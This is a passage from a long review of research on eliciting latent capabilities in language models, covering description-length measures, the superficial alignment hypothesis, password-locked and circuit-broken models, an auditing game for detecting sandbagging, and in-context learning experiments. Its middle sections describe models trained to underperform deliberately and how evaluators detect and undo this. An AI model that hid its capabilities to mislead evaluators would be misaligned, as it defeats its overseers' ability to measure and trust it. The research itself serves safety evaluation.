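EDL depends on how the model is trained as well as on what it knows. Suppose researchers train the first of the two invented models again with a much lower learning rate. Its losses might fall gradually over 50 examples, and its EDL could end up higher than the taught model's 40.6 bits. The capability would be just as latent as before, but it would look taught. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as real, since some training methods extract information more efficiently than others, and recommend using the same method for every model in a comparison. This treats the models equally, but the result can still be wrong if the chosen method happens to suit one model better. It seems safer to tune the training separately for each model and compare the lowest EDL at which each reaches the target loss.

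Like test scores, EDL varies with the choice and order of examples, and Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting how much it varies. This variation matters most for elicitation, where one unusually clear or confusing example can account for much of the total EDL.

An EDL near zero can mean that there was nothing to learn, that the model already did the task well, or that training failed. The loss before and after training usually shows which. EDL can't show whether a model understands a task or has found a statistical shortcut, because it only measures how much better the model predicts. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning, and extending it to reinforcement learning would take further work. Donoway and colleagues describe the toy models as illustrations. Real networks don't learn isolated facts after seeing each one once, and they learn format and substance together.

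### Measurements on real models

*Bits That Count*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the experimental companion to this theory. It reports that EDL follows different patterns for elicitation and teaching across several model families and sizes. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on models including versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B (TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories). As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. It was near zero in the control with shuffled labels, as the theory predicts.

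In the most informative experiment, researchers first taught a model a skill that the target task requires, such as multiplication written with operator notation, and then measured EDL on the target task. This cut the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the rising pattern typical of teaching changed to the falling pattern typical of elicitation. Because the task stayed the same, this evidence is more convincing than a comparison of two tasks, where one may be harder. Practice with numbers of any kind might still have helped a little, and researchers could measure how much by first teaching a comparison model an unrelated numerical skill.

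The companion work also looks at how much information the trained parameters can hold. To save memory, developers often use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of parameters. One popular method, LoRA, adds small matrices to the network and trains only those. If a task requires more information than the trained parameters can hold, the model performs worse than it would with full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues report that this happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when training elicited a capability, and above 1 bit per parameter when it taught one.

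This could help developers choose how many parameters to train, but its bearing on the difference between elicitation and teaching is less clear. If the limit depended only on how many bits each parameter can store, it should be the same in both cases. Donoway and colleagues attribute the gap to the different amounts of information that the two kinds of learning require, but they leave the thresholds' theoretical basis and exact values as open questions. For now, the thresholds are best treated as an observed regularity. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests a related test, based on how much of a capability becomes accessible as more parameters are trained.

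### The superficial alignment hypothesis

EDL describes one training run at a time, whereas the superficial alignment hypothesis is about language models in general. It holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities, and that post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow) mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. "Alignment" here means adapting a model to its users' requests.

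Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in a 2023 paper called *LIMA* ("less is more for alignment"). They found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. That is a tiny amount of data compared with what is used in pretraining.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points out that other researchers have defended the hypothesis on different grounds. Some emphasise how few parameters fine-tuning has to change. Others show that a carefully written prompt can make a pretrained model follow instructions without further training. It isn't obvious how to compare a thousand examples with a small LoRA adapter or a page of instructions, or whether they are evidence for the same claim.

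The critics have had a similar problem, because the original wording doesn't define knowledge or capability. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after a small amount of fine-tuning. Performance on many tasks kept improving with more fine-tuning, so they concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Chen and colleagues (2025) defined "superficial" knowledge as whatever a model can use after training only its final layer, which turns internal activity into words. This knowledge wasn't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks.

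### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to measure all of this on one scale, the length of a computer program. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score. For example, a program that solves 90% of grade-school maths problems would presumably have to be very long, since it must interpret English, work out the steps of a solution and do the arithmetic.

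A program with access to a pretrained model can be much shorter, because it can call on the model for most of this. Its minimum length is the task's complexity given the model. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information that the model contains about the task:

information in the model = complexity without the model − complexity with the model

On this reading, the superficial alignment hypothesis states that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

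Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly. The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can compute it. But any program that works gives an upper limit on the shortest length, so the researchers looked for short programs that perform well.

They measured the combined length of a Python script and everything it loads, except the pretrained model and standard software libraries. Some of their programs contain a prompt, with or without an explanation of the task. Others contain a compressed set of training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering any questions. A third group contains the weights of a trained adapter, such as LoRA, usually stored at 16 bits per parameter.

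The programs that contain training data work much like Alice's messages. They use the model to compress each batch of examples before training on it, so examples that the model already predicts well take fewer bits. Unlike Bob, the program doesn't have the questions in advance, so it must store them too. Task complexity also includes the information that remains unpredictable at the end of training, which EDL subtracts. In the two invented runs, task complexity would count 4.9 and 46.2 bits for the answers, compared with 3.3 and 40.6 for EDL, plus the bits for the questions and the script.

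### How short the programs are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the open models SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo3, in versions with 7 and 32 billion. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

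The researchers' script takes up most of those bits, 3,704 for a prompt and 2,832 for training on examples. That leaves the maths program room for either 654 bits of compressed prompt or 1,526 bits of compressed training data, both less than 200 bytes. At such lengths, the measurement depends a lot on the choice of programming language and on which libraries are left out of the count. Changing the language can alter task complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task, but if that amount were a few thousand bits, it would be as large as the whole program.

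Higher scores required longer programs. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions, all three models reached their maximum at slightly over 1.25 megabytes. In general, prompts worked best for the shortest programs, training examples for medium lengths, and adapters for the longest. Asking which kind of adaptation is truly superficial therefore makes little sense, because each is the most compact way to reach a different level of performance.

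The researchers also ran the same search at three stages of training. The best score they could reach on GSM8K was 1.1% with a randomly initialised version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 and 67.6% with the pretrained version, so pretraining made good performance possible. But reaching 67.6% took about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes), and the smaller SmolLM3 only levelled off at 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes).

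The 6.2-gigabyte program is probably just a complete copy of the fine-tuned model, since storing 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 48 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. A program could instead store the training data and repeat the fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest dataset at about 30 million bits, or roughly 4 megabytes, so the true complexity may be far below a gigabyte. They make the same argument against a rival method that uses one bit for every parameter.

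After post-training, the models needed hardly any more information. Their scores changed little once programs were longer than 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes (the paper's conclusion puts the figure at less than a kilobyte). Post-training also raised the best scores, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K.

The researchers interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining easier to access. But as they acknowledge, both models' post-training data included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval. A post-trained model might therefore need only a short program because it has already practised the task, and the higher best scores suggest that it learned something from that practice. Task complexity measures how much information a model lacks at a given moment, so it can't show which stage of training supplied the rest.

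### Does this answer the critics?

Raghavendra and Lambert objected that performance keeps improving with more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the score one wants. A short program may be enough for 72%, while 90% may need a much longer one. This reply is reasonable and removes the contradiction between the two sets of results, but it does so partly by weakening the hypothesis. *LIMA* claimed that models learn their capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues claim that a small program is enough for relatively high scores on many tasks, which means post-training could still teach a good deal.

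Their reply to Chen and colleagues is stronger. They trained only the final layer of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 on GSM8K, which gave neither short programs nor high scores. Other methods did better with less information, so the failure of final-layer training doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. The knowledge may have been in a form that the final layer alone couldn't use.

According to the hypothesis, tasks are complex without a pretrained model, but nobody knows how to find the shortest program that can do grade-school maths without one. The poor results with untrained networks suggest that this program would be long, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues couldn't measure its length, so they couldn't measure how much information the pretrained models contain about any task.

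A short program can still be hard to find. Task complexity counts only the length of the final program, not the work and data that went into finding it. A password-locked model has a very low task complexity because the program only has to contain the password, but that doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know the password. For safety testing, task complexity indicates how little someone would need to be told to use a capability, whereas an experiment with a fixed number of examples comes closer to measuring how hard it would be for them to bring it out on their own.

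### Is there a sharp boundary?

The idea of elicitation suggests that a capability is either in the model or not. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes behaviour the model could already reach more likely from training that extends the range of behaviour it can reach. This distinction does not match the usual division between training methods. Supervised fine-tuning can teach, because good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour that it would never have produced itself. Reinforcement learning can merely amplify what the model already does, especially when developers keep the trained model close to the original.

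The definition is useful, but "could already reach" must mean more than "could possibly produce", because a language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability. Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off, such as one success in a thousand attempts. Under that cut-off, a model that succeeds once in 900 attempts has the capability and one that succeeds once in 1,100 doesn't, although the two are practically the same. Vergara-Browne and colleagues face the same problem, as they see no principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how high the score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. They therefore report the whole trade-off between length and score.

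The coupon-collector model has no natural boundary between revealing and teaching either, because the amount left to learn is proportional to the number of missing facts. A language model that starts out knowing none of the 100 facts has 300 bits to absorb. If it already knows 90, it has 30 bits to absorb, and if it knows 99, it has 3.

When a single run involves both elicitation and teaching, which one dominates can depend on whether we measure the improvement in loss or the information learned. Suppose a model knows 90 of the 100 facts but doesn't realise what the questions are asking for. Working that out takes 3.3 bits, as in the elicited run above, and lowers the loss by 2.8 bits on every question. Learning the ten missing facts takes 30 bits, but only one question in ten needs one of them, so the average loss falls by just 0.3 bits. Elicitation therefore accounts for about 90% of the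 improvement but only about 10% of the information.

The signature of elicitation would also mislead here. If the two losses add up, EDL per example falls steeply at first, almost levels off between roughly 80 and 120 examples, and never rises. A researcher who relied on the falling curve would classify the run as elicitation and overlook the ten new facts. That mistake wouldn't matter for many purposes, but it would if the ten facts were the dangerous part.

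In measurements on real models, the thresholds for elicitation and teaching were about 100 times apart, and teaching a model one component skill was enough to change the pattern. *Bits That Count* concludes that the patterns reliably distinguish the two. This is good evidence that the clear cases differ, in the way that a model with no French differs from a fluent one that hasn't identified translation as the task. It is weaker evidence of a boundary between them, since a smooth scale would also produce a large gap if most of the tasks came from its two ends.

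Researchers could test the distinction directly by teaching a model a quarter, half or three quarters of a component skill, then measuring EDL on the target task. If EDL fell steadily as the model was taught more of the skill, "elicited" and "taught" would be two ends of a scale. A sudden drop would suggest that the model had begun to use the skill as a whole, and would give researchers a reason to separate eliciting from teaching at that point.

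## How few demonstrations bring out a capability that was deliberately hidden?

When researchers have deliberately hidden a capability in a model, one worked example is often enough to bring it out if the task calls for a long written answer. Researchers hide capabilities themselves because they know of only a few natural cases, and in those it is hard to tell what the model could do beforehand. For example, if safety training stops a behaviour and a little more training brings it back, the second round may have uncovered the old ability or taught it again. When researchers hide a capability themselves, they know that it is there and what score full elicitation should reach.

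### Building a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues train a capable model to copy what they call the strong policy when the prompt contains a password and the weak policy when it doesn't. The strong policy gives good answers, usually from a capable model with extra training on the task. The weak policy is a much smaller model.

Their usual password is "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they put at both ends of the prompt. When training the weak behaviour, they give 80% of the prompts a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." This teaches the model to respond to the real password and not to any odd sentence. They also train the small model on the strong policy's answers before the large model learns to copy it, because otherwise the small model often makes no real attempt at the task.

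| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden capability | Weak model it copies | Demonstrations used to elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critique | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's critiques |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Correct answers |

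For the code critiques, the researchers had GPT-4 put a mistake into a working program and explain the mistake. The locked model passes if its own explanation of that mistake is close enough in meaning to GPT-4's. A separate scoring program measures the closeness, and the researchers set the pass mark after checking 50 critiques by hand. This is a rougher test than running code or checking a number. A fifth task, applying simple functions to strings of digits, tests whether the way the researchers hide a capability affects the results.

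The researchers try to elicit the hidden capability without the password, which they use only to measure the ceiling.

### One demonstration or a few hundred

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MMLU, recovering the hidden performance took a few hundred demonstrations. Each fine-tuning run on the long-answer tasks took about an hour on one GPU.

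Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers are more informative and harder to memorise. A worked solution shows how to approach a problem, whereas the letter of the correct option gives only about 2 bits of information. A model can also memorise four letters without changing how it answers any other question.

The training settings may also explain part of the difference. The learning rate for MMLU was a tenth of the rate for the other tasks, so each update changed the model less. MMLU was also a stricter test of prompting, because the researchers had trained the model to answer badly even though every prompt included a correctly answered question.

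"One demonstration" here means training on one example hundreds of times. The researchers tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes for a single example, and 64, 128 and 256 passes for four. In each case they reported the setting with the best average score on the test problems. This probably raised the scores only slightly, because there were only three settings to choose from.

The kind of trigger made little difference. In one version without a password, the model answered mathematics problems well in English but poorly in Spanish with plain-text notation. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to improve its Spanish answers, although its training had contained only poor ones. Using a different weak model also changed little.

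### Demonstrations from the wrong topic, or of poor quality

Evaluators may have good demonstrations for only some of the problems they care about. In the transfer tests mentioned earlier, Greenblatt and colleagues used 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as algebra, to unlock performance in the others. In mathematics, this worked as well as using demonstrations from every area, whether they divided the problems by topic or by difficulty. It usually worked on MMLU too, though some subjects transferred better than others. When they hid both coding and mathematics abilities in one model, demonstrations of either skill helped bring out the other.

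The transfer between areas occurred even when each area had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that giving correct answers in general stands out more to the model than giving correct answers in a particular area, such as biology. But separate passwords also hid the capability less well, which could explain some of the transfer. Models with separate passwords did better without a password and worse with one than models with a single password, especially when the areas were levels of difficulty, which are hard to tell apart.

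The hiding similarly spread to subjects the researchers left out of the locking training. The model still underperformed on a left-out subject, and demonstrations from that subject were no more effective than usual.

Poor demonstrations are a more serious problem, because adding more of them does not remove the shortfall we saw with Llama 7B's answers. Stopping training early, before the model had fully copied the weaker answers, improved results slightly in mathematics and hardly at all elsewhere. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of the model. If the newer model is much better than the older one, such a test could miss the difference.

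In code critique, even good demonstrations did not fully recover the strong policy's performance. That policy had been trained with reinforcement learning, which made it better than a model trained only to copy GPT-4's critiques. The demonstrations were therefore worse than the critiques the locked model could already write.

### Grading answers instead of demonstrating them

Sometimes evaluators can't write good answers but can recognise them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with several kinds of reinforcement learning. The simplest is expert iteration, in which the model attempts 640 problems, a program marks the attempts, and the model trains on the best 64. They repeated this cycle 50 times. In another method, iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model writes two answers to each problem and trains to prefer the better one.

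Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and critique. They needed far more material than supervised fine-tuning, since 50 rounds of expert iteration require 32,000 marked answers. That may still be easy for an evaluator with an automatic marker, but it is a much larger exposure than one demonstration.

Reinforcement learning did worse in mathematics. Pythia 1B is very bad at mathematics, so a model that copies it produces few correct solutions to reinforce. When the researchers trained models to produce random text without the password, there were usually no successful outputs to reinforce.

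Training the model first on a few answers from Pythia 7B, which is better than Pythia 1B but still weak, often helped reinforcement learning reach high scores in fewer steps. Poor demonstrations can therefore be useful even though they don't fully recover the capability on their own, as long as someone can grade the model's later answers.

These experiments may overstate how well reinforcement learning brings out hidden capabilities. The researchers had trained the weak model to attempt the task, so the locked model occasionally got something right. A model that hides a capability for some other reason might never produce a good answer to reinforce.

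### Is an artificial lock too easy to undo?

A password lock is a thin layer of training on top of a model that already has the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Jain and colleagues in which fine-tuning made only superficial changes that were easy to reverse. One demonstration might therefore work because the lock is weak. Latent capabilities that nobody deliberately hid might take much more training to bring out.

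The digit task tests part of this objection. Each problem gives a model four digits and the names of some functions to apply in order, drawn from a set of 32. The strong policy applies them all correctly, while the weak policy treats 16 of the 32 as if they left the digits unchanged. The researchers trained some small networks (18 million parameters) on the locked behaviour from the start, and taught others the full task before adding the lock.

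The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same degree, though they all unlocked eventually and the number of demonstrations was still small. So the objection is partly right, but a factor of four would only raise the number of demonstrations needed from one to four. The factor might be larger in a large language model, and results from networks with 18 million parameters on a toy task are weak evidence either way.

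Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on the weak policy's own answers, which should teach them nothing new. The models' scores still rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. Scores didn't rise in networks locked from the start, although the researchers call that result preliminary. Almost any training seems able to weaken a lock that fine-tuning added. The researchers attribute only a small part of their main results to this effect, partly because it was strongest after four times as many training passes as they normally used.

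Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a few dozen training steps or fewer removed older locks on hidden capabilities, even when the training text was unrelated chat. A newer lock withstood that much training but failed with more.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, offer a possible explanation for how a single example could bring out a hidden capability. They locked eleven models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so that the models answered school science questions poorly without a password. They then compared each model's internal activity with and without the password. Much of the difference lay along a single direction at each of a few layers. When they gradually moved one model's activity from its locked value towards its unlocked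 value, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then rose sharply. If other password locks work this way, fine-tuning only has to push a few internal values past a threshold, and one example could plausibly be enough to do that.

Locked models have also practised the hidden capability more than ordinary models have practised most of their latent ones, a difference the digit task leaves out. The researchers train the locked model to give good answers to 40% of the problems when the password is present, or about 1,500 in coding and 5,000 in mathematics, and go through them eight times. A demonstration then only has to bring back something the model has recently done thousands of times in the same form. Most natural latent capabilities have had no such practice. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that their results are therefore less informative about accidental failures of elicitation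 than about deliberate underperformance.

Natural capabilities may still be easier to bring out than hidden ones in some cases. Nobody trained Qwen2.5-32B, the model in the opening example, to hide its mathematical ability, so its 20 worked solutions didn't have to undo any such training. A model that only misunderstands what kind of answer the user wants might be easier to correct than a password-locked one. The number of demonstrations needed to unlock a password-locked model is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary model needs, since it could be too high or too low.

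Locked models are more useful for testing the methods. Evaluators have good reason not to rely on a method that can't recover a capability researchers know is there. Success shows only that the method can work, and a harder lock would make a better test.

### A harder lock

Hofstätter and colleagues used circuit-breaking to try to build a model with a hidden capability that, as before, a password reveals. Circuit-breaking disrupts the internal activity that leads to an unwanted kind of output, and developers had already used it to stop models from producing harmful text.

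On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the capability in both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on both. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and their results suggest that combining methods works better than using one alone.

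*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports a less favourable result for fine-tuning. It gives accuracy figures for base and instruction-trained Mistral models with the same two kinds of lock. One of the methods is prefilling, where the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

| Method | Password-locked: base | Password-locked: instruction-trained | Circuit-broken: base | Circuit-broken: instruction-trained |
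|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt did much better than full fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues' results would lead us to expect the opposite. Each fine-tuning score is an average of five runs, and for most scores the runs varied a lot. The password-locked base model scored 28% after full fine-tuning, plus or minus 17 points, so some runs may have done far better than others. Unsuitable training settings could produce this pattern, but we can't confirm that from the figures alone.

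The prompting methods also gave inconsistent results. On the circuit-broken base model, a prefilled answer reached 61%, while five examples reached only 27%. An evaluator who tried just one method could have got a very misleading score.

Le and colleagues had better results with fine-tuning, which recovered 90% to 103% of the gap on their eleven password-locked models. They also dispute the finding that steering fails. Earlier attempts added a fixed adjustment to the model's activity, which may not move it past the threshold. When Le and colleagues instead set the activity to its unlocked value, they recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. The same method recovered 99% and 94% on two password-locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and 44% on a Gemma model.

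Two pairs of examples were enough to find the direction and recover 97% of the gap. These pairs aren't directly comparable to Greenblatt and colleagues' single demonstration, because each includes the model's internal activity with the password switched on. An auditor who didn't know the password would need another source of honest behaviour. Without the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Their method is better evidence of how the lock works than of how little an outside auditor would need.

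On a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, steering slightly lowered the score, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still scored within four percentage points of its ceiling when they entered the password, so anyone who had relied on that fine-tuning would have badly underestimated its capability.

This result seems to conflict with Hofstätter and colleagues' success with fine-tuning on circuit-broken models, and with the 58% in the table. Different researchers built and trained their circuit-broken models in different ways, so the hidden capability may be harder to bring out in some than in others. It would be risky to quote any single number of demonstrations as the amount that undoes circuit-breaking.

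Le and colleagues also show that the choice of test can exaggerate success. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers checked only which answer letter the model ranked highest. When the model generated text freely, its output was often incoherent, and steering recovered only 35% of the gap in coherent answers.

### Finding the underperformers in an auditing game

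In all these experiments, the researchers trying to elicit a capability knew it was there. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

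Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were underperforming. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, and Oak only on a set of computer-security puzzles. Oak's password was the indentation in the description of its software tools. Two of the other three models had harmless quirks that made them look suspicious, such as frequent double negatives.

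At first the blue team could not train the models. After 160 hours of work, mostly reading transcripts and trying different prompts, they had correctly classified one of the five models. They mistook Cedar for a harmless model and all three harmless models for underperforming ones. Prompting misled them because many prompts raised the harmless models' scores as much as the underperforming models' scores.

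In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune. For each test, they trained a model on one successful transcript from a stronger model for many passes and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose sharply, roughly in line with how much it had been holding back on each test, and the team identified it correctly.

They did worse with Oak. They had rightly suspected it in the first phase, but in the second they trained it on general reasoning and coding examples and saw no improvement on the security puzzles. This helped persuade them that Oak was harmless. They had run out of time to train it on the puzzles. When the researchers trained Oak on a single puzzle demonstration after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

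Greenblatt and colleagues' encouraging results on transfer therefore have limits. Training on one test usually helped Cedar on the others, because Cedar underperformed almost everywhere. Oak's lock covered one narrow kind of task, and demonstrations of other tasks did not remove it. Evaluators who suspect that a model is hiding a particular capability should use a demonstration of that capability if they have one.

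Oak's results also show that a model's score with the password isn't always the best it can do. Entering the password improved Oak's score by only 13 points, and one demonstration recovered about 270% of that gap. A single transcript seems unlikely to have taught Oak so much about computer security. Oak could probably already do better than its score with the password, and the demonstration brought out that ability as well. Cedar also scored higher after training than it did with its password.

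Harmless models sometimes improved for what may be the same reason. After a single demonstration, one of them gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which the blue team had for comparison, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. A demonstration from an unrelated coding test helped that copy just as much. Most models reached nearly 100% on noughts and crosses, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

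A large gain after one example therefore doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing deliberate underperformance may be easier than detecting it. They recommend training models on demonstrations of the task before relying on their scores in tests for dangerous capabilities. Their evidence comes from two password-locked models made from the same original, and they warn that it might be harder to bring out the capabilities of a model that chose to underperform for its own reasons.

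## How many examples or trained parameters do ordinary pretrained models need?

An ordinary pretrained model, with nothing deliberately hidden in it, sometimes needs only a few examples or trained parameters. Eight examples in a prompt can help even a very small model with a familiar kind of question, and training a hundred parameters can give up to half the improvement of full fine-tuning. But the amount needed depends heavily on what the model lacks. Learning a fact that was rare in its training data may take dozens of repetitions, and learning a language that was absent from that data may take a whole book.

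Ordinary pretrained models have no password to enter, so researchers have to estimate a model's best possible performance, and they know less about what it could do beforehand. Many experiments therefore change the examples to see which part of them affects performance.

### Recognising a task or learning one

Researchers call it in-context learning when examples in a prompt improve a model's performance on a task. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each followed by the label "positive" or "negative". A model pretrained on thousands of reviews can already classify a reviewer's opinion, and these labels indicate that it should do so. If the labels are "foo" and "bar" instead, the model has to infer from the examples which label goes with which opinion.

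*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *task recognition*, where the examples only identify a task the model already knows, from *task learning*, where the model learns a new link between inputs and answers. Incorrect labels help to separate the two because they still show the kind of task but not the correct answers.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave the models 16 examples in the prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, some models kept more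 than 90% of the improvement they got from correct examples.

Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the questions with unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted a label from the text, but by at most 2 points when the researchers measured how well each label predicted the text, since the model then didn't have to produce a label. Using more than eight examples helped little.

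We would expect roughly this result if the examples only have to identify the task. Min and colleagues took it as strong evidence that the models did not rely on the link between inputs and labels.

### What later experiments corrected

That conclusion was too strong. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the test on open models with up to 70 billion parameters, using every number of examples that fit in the prompt. It also measured the probability the models gave to the right label. When correctly labeled examples let a model beat guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse.

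They suggest several reasons why the earlier study missed this. Accuracy can stay the same while the probability of the right answer falls. The harm from random labels grows with the number of examples, and Min and colleagues mostly used 16. Random labels affect larger models more, but only one model in the earlier study had over 20 billion parameters. Some of the earlier scores may also have been so close to chance that random labels could barely lower them.

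Pan and colleagues found a similar effect of size. With random labels, average accuracy on 16 datasets stayed roughly flat as they tried larger models and more examples. Even the smallest models scored above guessing with eight randomly labelled examples, by about 10 points for a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 and about 5 points for an OPT model of the same size.

The researchers then replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers. Small models did about equally badly however many examples they were given, but the largest ones improved steadily. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT needed only 16 examples to match their scores with ordinary labels.

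Task learning in this sense can still fall far short of learning a new capability. A model that learns to write 1 for a favourable review may already have been able to recognise favourable reviews, in which case the examples only taught it which label to use. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have connected the examples to concepts from pretraining, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Larger models and more examples also helped less on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

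Kossen and colleagues give a better example of a prompt that supplies something new. They took private messages between two of the researchers, which could not have been in any model's pretraining text, and asked models who wrote each one. The Llama 2 models did significantly better than guessing, and their accuracy rose with more examples. Pretraining probably gave the models the general ability to compare writing styles, but they must have learned these two people's styles from the prompt.

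Some evidence suggests that task recognition and task learning use different parts of a network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that switching off one group of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, made task recognition collapse. Switching off another group mainly reduced accuracy, and the models still seemed to choose from the possible labels, but less well.

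### Examples that contradict pretraining

Reversed labels are a harder test than random ones because the examples consistently contradict what the model learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) labeled every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", with 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversal would score below 50%.

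Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A perfect reversal would have taken it to 9.7%, so the model mostly followed the examples. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

Extra training on instructions made models more resistant to reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% accuracy with these labels, but the instruction-trained versions stayed at or above chance. Yet the same training improved their use of meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest version. An evaluator who tested only one of these abilities could misjudge how well the model responds to examples in general.

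Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy on reversed labels levelled off, and none of the extra instructions they tried fully solved the problem. The results for text-davinci-002 seem to contradict this, although that model also followed the reversal imperfectly. Kossen and colleagues also found that examples near the end of the prompt had more influence than earlier ones.

It is still unclear whether small models can follow reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that they cannot, but in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters improved on some datasets when they saw examples with reversed labels. These results may be compatible, since a model can improve a little without following the reversal most of the time.

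Models handle reversed labels better with fine-tuning than with prompting. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports tests in which models had to answer "No" when the correct answer was "Yes", and vice versa. Models given examples only in the prompt did poorly, while models that were fine-tuned and also given examples in the prompt did especially well.

With fewer than ten examples, the models that were only fine-tuned scored higher than the prompted models, even though they were still close to guessing. The prompted models solved the logical problems correctly but had not yet learned to reverse their answers, so their answers counted as wrong. A model can therefore score worse than guessing because it has the capability being tested.

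### Hundreds of examples and a grammar book

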